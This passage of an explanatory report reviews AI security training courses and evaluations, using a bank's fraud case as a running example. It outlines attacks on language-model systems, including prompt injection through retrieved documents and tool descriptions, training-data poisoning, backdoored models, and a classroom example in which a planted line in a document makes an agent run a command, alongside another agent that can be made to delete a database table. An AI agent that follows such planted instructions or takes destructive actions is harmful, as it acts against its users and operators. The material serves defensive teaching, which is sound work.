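The framework advises trying to reproduce the original attack on a retrained version before it goes live. In the fraudster's case, staff would rerun the marked-ticket test from the bank's threat model. The bank can then bring the assistant back in stages, starting with 5% of customers, for instance, and monitor it more closely than usual.

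## What should security teams be taught, and does the training work?

Few people at the bank know enough to decide which versions of a model to withdraw. Its security analysts can read a login record but may never have seen a dataset version, while its data scientists understand dataset versions but may never have seen a login record.

Many companies now sell AI security courses. The courses differ widely in what learners practise, and there is little evidence on whether they make a team better at stopping attacks.

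### Skills and tasks for each role

No one needs to learn every AI security skill. TryHackMe's *What AI Security Skills Should Defenders Actually Learn in 2026?*, a post from an online training company, recommends that people add the AI security skills relevant to their existing jobs. Analysts learn to spot attacks on AI systems in their logs, engineers learn to deploy models securely, and penetration testers learn to attack language models. This approach is sensible, but the post leaves out machine-learning engineers, who control the training data and packages, and managers, who can approve a budget or take a service offline.

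The table lists two suggested skills for each role at the bank. Each skill comes with a practical task, because someone who can define data poisoning may still not be able to find the fraudster's tickets.

| Role | Skill | Task that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Spot a stolen key | Find the first unauthorised request in a week of logs and bills, then cancel the right key without stopping the live assistant |
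| Analyst | Trace a manipulated answer | Start from a customer's complaint and find the model version and tickets behind a wrong phone number |
| Security engineer | Control what servers load | Make a server refuse an unsigned model, a model with a changed chat template and a model signed by a stranger, but load the approved one |
| Security engineer | Contain a training job | Block the job from unknown addresses and from the folder of approved models, and show that it still finishes |
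| Tester | Test beyond the chat window | Cross three trust boundaries in a test copy of the system, leaving a harmless marker file each time |
| Tester | Report what a test can't rule out | Try an attack 100 times without success and state the highest success rate that is still plausible |
| Machine-learning engineer | Recover from poisoned data | Restore the last clean dataset version, retrain, and list every model and copy that used the bad one |
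| Machine-learning engineer | Update packages safely | Install an approved update from a lock file, and explain why the installer rejected another |
| Manager | Act quickly | In a Saturday-night rehearsal, have the assistant's access to customer accounts cut off within ten minutes |
| Manager | Accept a risk knowingly | Choose between two controls with money for only one, and record who owns the remaining risk |

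The tasks need harmless cases as well as attacks. If every model in the engineer's test were bad, a server that refused all models would pass. The analyst's logs should also include a busy day with an innocent cause, such as an advertising campaign.

Learners may also pass by guessing. In the final task of TryHackMe's *AI Supply Chain Security*, learners consider four candidate models and three threats, then decide which model to put into production. If only one of the four is safe, someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of choosing it. The bank could ask for a reason for each rejection, or set the task five times with new models each time. A guesser would get all five right about once in 1,000 attempts.

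Before trainees split up by role, they could all spend a morning sorting incident reports into manipulation, hijacking and accidents, since practitioners in the earlier interviews confused them. *Securing AI/ML Systems*, a course syllabus from the US training provider Graduate School USA, includes the related skill of distinguishing a decline in performance from a compromise. In a good exercise, trainees would be given one wrong phone number with three possible causes (a poisoned ticket, an injected instruction and an invented answer) and would work out which record would tell them apart.

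### The main courses and certificates

SANS, a large security-training company, offers an introductory course, *SEC411*, for security staff with no AI experience. It takes three days with an instructor or 24 hours of self-paced study, and the self-paced version costs $2,999. Its five labs contain more than 125 tasks. Learners have access for four months, during which SANS updates the material. An earlier brochure describes a two-day course with three labs, so people who took it at different times may have practised different things.

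SANS's *SEC545* is longer and more technical. Over five days, learners train a model on Amazon's SageMaker and attack Airflow, a tool that schedules data jobs and can expose credentials. They also create a backdoored model, then add the scanner ModelScan to a deployment pipeline and test it on a backdoored model. A malicious file that ModelScan misses would be a useful addition. SANS advertises 20 labs, but the syllabus lists 19, including the initial set-up and a closing capture-the-flag exercise with six questions.

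Practical DevSecOps' *Certified AI Security Professional (CAISP)* gives learners 60 days of access to more than 50 browser-based labs. They scan a malicious pickle file, build models with hidden behaviour, and sign and verify a model. In the exam, they have six hours to solve five challenges and another 24 hours to write a report.

The syllabus lists 29 of the exercises, and about ten teach learners to build or use ordinary AI tools, such as a summariser or a speech-to-text system. That may suit a security engineer who has never handled a model, but it would waste a machine-learning engineer's time. The certificate never expires, which is odd because the field changes so quickly.

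People can prepare for CompTIA's SecAI+ exam with or without a course. According to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, the exam launched on 17 February 2026 and has at most 60 questions, some of them practical, with a 60-minute limit. CompTIA estimates that its full preparation course takes 30–60 hours and its separate labs take 15–25 hours.

In CompTIA's (2025) exam objectives, securing AI systems accounts for only 40% of the marks, using AI in security work for 24%, and basic concepts and governance for the rest. The objectives include poisoning, supply-chain attacks and endpoint access, but not model signing or unsafe file formats. They also list "hallucinations" and "overreliance" among attacks, although both can happen without an attacker. The bank's staff would need to unlearn this classification before investigating an incident.

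Graduate School USA covers the lifecycle more evenly. Its 12-hour course, *Securing AI/ML Systems*, has separate modules on data, model integrity, the supply chain and deployment pipelines. The only exercise in the outline is a closing workshop in which learners build a threat model for a fictional system. Its one-day introduction, *AI Security Fundamentals for the Cyber Workforce Course*, costs $899 and is based mainly on frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS. For analysts, its *AI Security Monitoring and Incident Response Course* includes a table that matches observed signals to likely causes.

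TryHackMe's *AI1 Training Content* describes an online, lab-based beginners' certificate with 13 practical scenarios. Learners have 48 hours to complete the exam, though TryHackMe expects it to take six to eight hours. They inspect pickle files and settings for tampering, then run suspicious models in isolation to look for triggers.

In the table below, "lab" means the syllabus describes an exercise on the subject, and "topic" means it lists the subject without one. The syllabuses come from the companies selling the courses, and they describe what the courses cover but don't show how well the courses teach it.

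| Course or certificate | Length | Practical work | Training data | Pipelines | Model files | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS SEC411 | 3 days or 24 hours | 5 labs | Topic | Topic | Topic | Topic |
| SANS SEC545 | 5 days or 30 hours | 20 labs, including a CTF | Topic | Lab | Lab | Topic |
| Practical DevSecOps CAISP | Self-paced, 60 days of lab access | 50+ labs | Lab on backdoors | Lab on packages | Lab | Topic |
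| CompTIA SecAI+ | 60-minute exam | Some practical questions, optional labs | Topic | Topic | Not listed | Topic |
| Graduate School USA introduction | 1 day | None listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Graduate School USA longer course | 12 hours | 1 workshop | Topic | Topic | Topic | Topic |
| TryHackMe AI1 | 6–8 hour exam | 13 scenarios | Not listed | Not listed | Lab | Not listed |

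### Does prompt injection crowd out the rest?

Most courses list a broad range of topics, but many of the labs focus mainly on prompt injection and related attacks. All five labs in SEC411 concern the text that a language model reads. Learners study how models work and how tokenizers split text, then carry out attacks using prompts, retrieved documents and MCP tool descriptions. The course also covers poisoned training data and pipeline security but has no lab on either. CAISP is better balanced, with about as many named exercises on backdoors, packages and model files as on prompts and agents.

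Courses for testers have a similar emphasis. OffSec's AI-300 syllabus (2026), for penetration testers, has 11 modules. Five deal with agents, groups of agents, retrieval, embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and MCP. One covers the supply chain and one covers infrastructure. OffSec's *AI-300* has 50 to 100 hours of material and a 24-hour practical exam, so even one module may involve a good deal of practice. The SANS course SEC536 has 15 labs in three sections, the second of which includes attacks on infrastructure.

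PentesterLab's *AI Security* has 58 online exercises, mostly on prompts, retrieval and agents, though one group covers pickle files and `trust_remote_code`. In one easy exercise, learners ask an unprotected model for its secret key.

Some courses that teach "poisoning" cover less than the word suggests. In AI1's "Data Poisoning" section, learners write malicious documents for an assistant to retrieve when it answers a question. This is an attack on retrieval, and staff can end it by deleting the document. If a model has been trained on the fraudster's tickets, deleting them doesn't change the model's weights, so the bank has to retrain it. Learners who practise only the retrieval attack don't learn to restore a dataset or work out which models used it. The document-poisoning exercise in SEC411 has the same limit.

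Other courses include work on training data. The organisers of the DEF CON hacking conference ran a two-day course, *Attacking & Defending AI Systems, MCP, RAG, AI Agents through AIGoat*, in Bahrain in November 2026. Learners poisoned a model's fine-tuning data and the documents it retrieved, then built defences and checked whether these caught the attack. The course ended with a timed capture-the-flag contest of eight to ten challenges. It was open only to government bodies and participants from Gulf states.

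The University of San Diego has a course on data provenance, secure model pipelines and adversarial attacks. Students design, test and defend machine-learning systems, and must take two other cybersecurity courses first. The training site Hack The Box has learners build models before they attack any. By the end of one early module, the reviewer 0xhackerfren had working models for detecting spam, unusual network traffic and malware.

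Prompt injection is worth teaching because most organisations use AI rather than build it, as Graduate School USA points out, and a company that only rents a model has no training data to protect. It is also easy to teach, since a learner needs only a browser and sees the result in seconds. A poisoning exercise takes longer to prepare because it requires training a model.

But prompt injection is only one of the six main threats to the bank. The most surprising gap in the training is key theft, because it also threatens companies that rent models. None of the labs named in the SEC411, SEC545 or CAISP syllabuses covers detecting a stolen model key from usage or billing records. SEC545 comes closest, with a simulated cloud break-in that learners investigate using logs.

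The bank could therefore send a security engineer to SEC545 or CAISP and write its own exercises on stolen keys and poisoned tickets. It already has most of the material, because it can reuse the tests in its threat model as exercises.

### Fifteen students and a chatbot for a bakery

After their survey of professionals, Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student received $50 for a one-hour session, with 15 minutes for each exercise and 30 minutes of questions.

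Most of the students already had security experience. The recruitment criteria specified "security or CTF enthusiasts", ten of the 15 specialised in information security, and about 93% had done CTFs before. Nine had used CTFs to learn about web attacks, nine to learn about cryptography, and only one to learn about attacks on machine learning.

Only the second exercise involves poisoning. In the first, students train a model to recognise six categories of bakery product by typing sentences until its confidence in every category passes 80%. This is ordinary training, though it shows how users' input can change a model. Twelve students solved this exercise. In the second, students have to feed misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot until it confuses the bakery's best-selling cookie with another product. Nobody solved it, although 53% of the students said 15 minutes was long enough.

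Before and after the exercises, the students rated their agreement with four statements:

| Statement | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I want to learn more | None |
| CTFs are good for learning security | Slightly less agreement |
| CTFs are good for learning other subjects, such as machine learning | More agreement |
| Machine learning and security are not correlated | More disagreement |

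In the ratings, interest in machine learning stayed the same and enthusiasm for CTFs as a way to learn security fell slightly. These results hardly support Kakkad and colleagues' conclusion that the approach "effectively engages interest" in attacks on machine learning.

The study also can't show that anyone learned to recognise or stop an attack, because it didn't test students' skills before and after the training. The closest it came was the poisoning exercise, which all 15 students failed. There was no control group either. After half an hour of machine-learning exercises, students may see a closer link between machine learning and security simply because the exercises drew their attention to it. Reading an article on the subject for the same amount of time might have changed their answers just as much.

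The study's two statistical tests add little. The team reports a link between students' educational background and their preference for CTFs (p = 0.006), but it miscalculated the same test in its survey of professionals, so this figure needs checking. It found no link between experience of CTFs and a preference for them, but so few students had never done a CTF that the test was very unlikely to detect a link.

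Exercise designers can still learn from the failures. The step from training a classifier to secretly corrupting one was probably too big. Kakkad and colleagues now propose an intermediate level and hints for newcomers. They would leave defences until the advanced level, but the bank's staff need to practise defence from the start. An easier first exercise for the staff would be to find 20 poisoned tickets among 2,000 and explain what the attacker wanted the model to learn.

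### Learning by attacking and fixing

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students build language-model applications before they attack them. In one exercise, students build an agent that answers plain-English questions about a database, and find that an attacker can make it delete the table of users. They then work with a version that runs only one kind of lookup and accepts only usernames made of letters and digits. Students see that these restrictions, written in ordinary code, stop the attacks without any change to the model.

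Another agent can look up documents and run commands on a computer. Its documents include a description of Bulbasaur, a Pokémon character, with an extra line that imitates the format of the agent's actions. When a user asks about Bulbasaur's abilities, the agent runs the command `curl`, which here harmlessly fetches the university's home page. It then reports that Bulbasaur's abilities are Growl, Tackle and Curl.

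The paper mainly describes a course, so it is better evidence of how to teach than of how much students learn. Its security exercises also focus on applications built around finished models, so they would not teach the bank's staff to protect training data. Later in the course, students use language models for security tasks with known answers, such as explaining malicious code. This teaches them to check a model's output, which matters to analysts who rely on a model to read their logs.

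Learners can also have an AI agent do an exercise for them, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition in which teams from three world regions used language models to solve security puzzles. The puzzles covered ordinary security, such as breaking weak encryption or exploiting a website, rather than attacks on machine learning. Teams completed more of the puzzles that required repeated testing and tools when an agent did some or all of the work by itself.

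This comparison shows what works in a competition but doesn't measure what participants learned. The 2025 scoring rules also gave up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised agents, even to teams that solved nothing. This may have made strong teams more likely to use agents, which would explain part of the difference.

Teams in the competition scored nothing for a correct answer unless they also submitted a record of how they reached it, such as their conversation with the model. That rule is worth copying. In an exercise, the bank could let staff use their normal AI tools, keep the logs and ask each person to explain one decision aloud. An analyst who cancels the right key because an agent recommended it should be able to point to the log entry that justified cancelling it.

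Xi and colleagues also mention two competitions, HackAPrompt and a red-teaming event at DEF CON's AI Village, in which people tried to make language models misbehave. The organisers collected the prompts, which are evidence that the models were vulnerable. They are weaker evidence of what the players learned, because a player may succeed on the two-hundredth try without knowing why and may be no better at preventing the attack. To measure learning, organisers would have to test players on unfamiliar systems before and after the event, and compare them with people who hadn't taken part.

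### A warning from a hospital

There is good evidence on another kind of security training, phishing training, and it is discouraging. In a trial published in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They decided at random who received which training, so differences in results between groups are unlikely to come from differences between the people in them.

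The researchers examined two common kinds of training: the annual course that all staff must take, and embedded training, which teaches people about phishing as part of a simulated attack. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that employees who had recently taken the annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction at 1.7%, which is small whether it means percentage points or a share of the original rate.

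This may be partly because people barely looked at the material. According to HR Dive, about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training, and a third closed the page without engaging with it.

These results may not apply to a course for specialists. A nurse who opens a phishing email decides in seconds while doing other work, whereas an engineer who approves a downloaded model has time to follow a procedure and checks models as part of the job. Five days of practical labs also provide far more training than a web page that someone closes after a minute. The outcomes differ too, since avoiding bad links takes constant attention, while restoring a dataset is a skill that a person either has or lacks.

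Some of the warning probably carries over. Specialists also forget things and skip dull material, and completing a course doesn't prove that they will act differently at work. The bank should count successful tasks rather than attendance, and use machines to enforce rules where possible instead of relying on memory. For example, a server can be configured to reject unsigned models at every load, whether or not the engineer who set it up remembers the training.

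The bank also shouldn't rely on a slide about data poisoning in the annual course. The slide would have all the weaknesses of the hospital's training and would mostly reach people who never handle training data.

### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share what they learn and respond to incidents together. Each team would include at least an analyst, a security engineer and a machine-learning engineer. Half the teams would take a practical course on the machine-learning lifecycle. The others would spend the same number of hours on general security training, so that extra time and attention couldn't explain the result. They could take the practical course after the trial.

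Each team would then look after a working copy of a realistic pipeline, with support tickets, a training job, a registry and a live assistant. Over two weeks, the organisers would launch attacks without telling the teams when. These might include poisoned tickets, a malicious package, a swapped model file, a stolen key and an injected instruction. The packages and files would carry harmless markers instead of real malware. Some weeks would contain no attack, to check whether the course had only taught people to raise more alarms.

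The organisers would test every team shortly after the course and again six months later, with different versions of the attacks so that nobody could succeed by remembering an answer. Both groups would have the same AI tools. The people marking the results wouldn't know which teams had taken which course, and the researchers would publish their analysis plan before the first test.

They would measure how many attacks each team found, how long it took, whether it restored the right versions and how many false alarms it raised. Average detection times can mislead because they leave out teams that missed the attack. Suppose 16 of 20 trained teams find the poisoned tickets, in ten hours on average, and only four of 20 untrained teams do, in three hours on average. The untrained teams look faster, even though 16 of them never found the attack. It would be fairer to compare the share of teams in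 each group that had found the attack after four hours, a day and two weeks.

The number of teams a trial needs depends on how large an effect the course has. Suppose 40% of untrained teams would find a particular attack and the course raises this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 97 teams in each group. If the course raised the share from 30% to 70%, about 24 teams per group would be enough. A team of six counts as one result because its members work on the same incident.

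No single bank has 48 suitable teams, let alone 194, so several companies or a large training provider would have to organise the trial. A provider could do it fairly cheaply with teams that had already booked. It would draw lots to send half on the course in spring and half in autumn, then test all of them in summer. This would compare the course with no new training, so it couldn't separate the effect of the content from that of the extra attention. The spring teams could take the delayed test in winter, but by then the autumn teams would have taken the course too, leaving no untrained group to compare them with.
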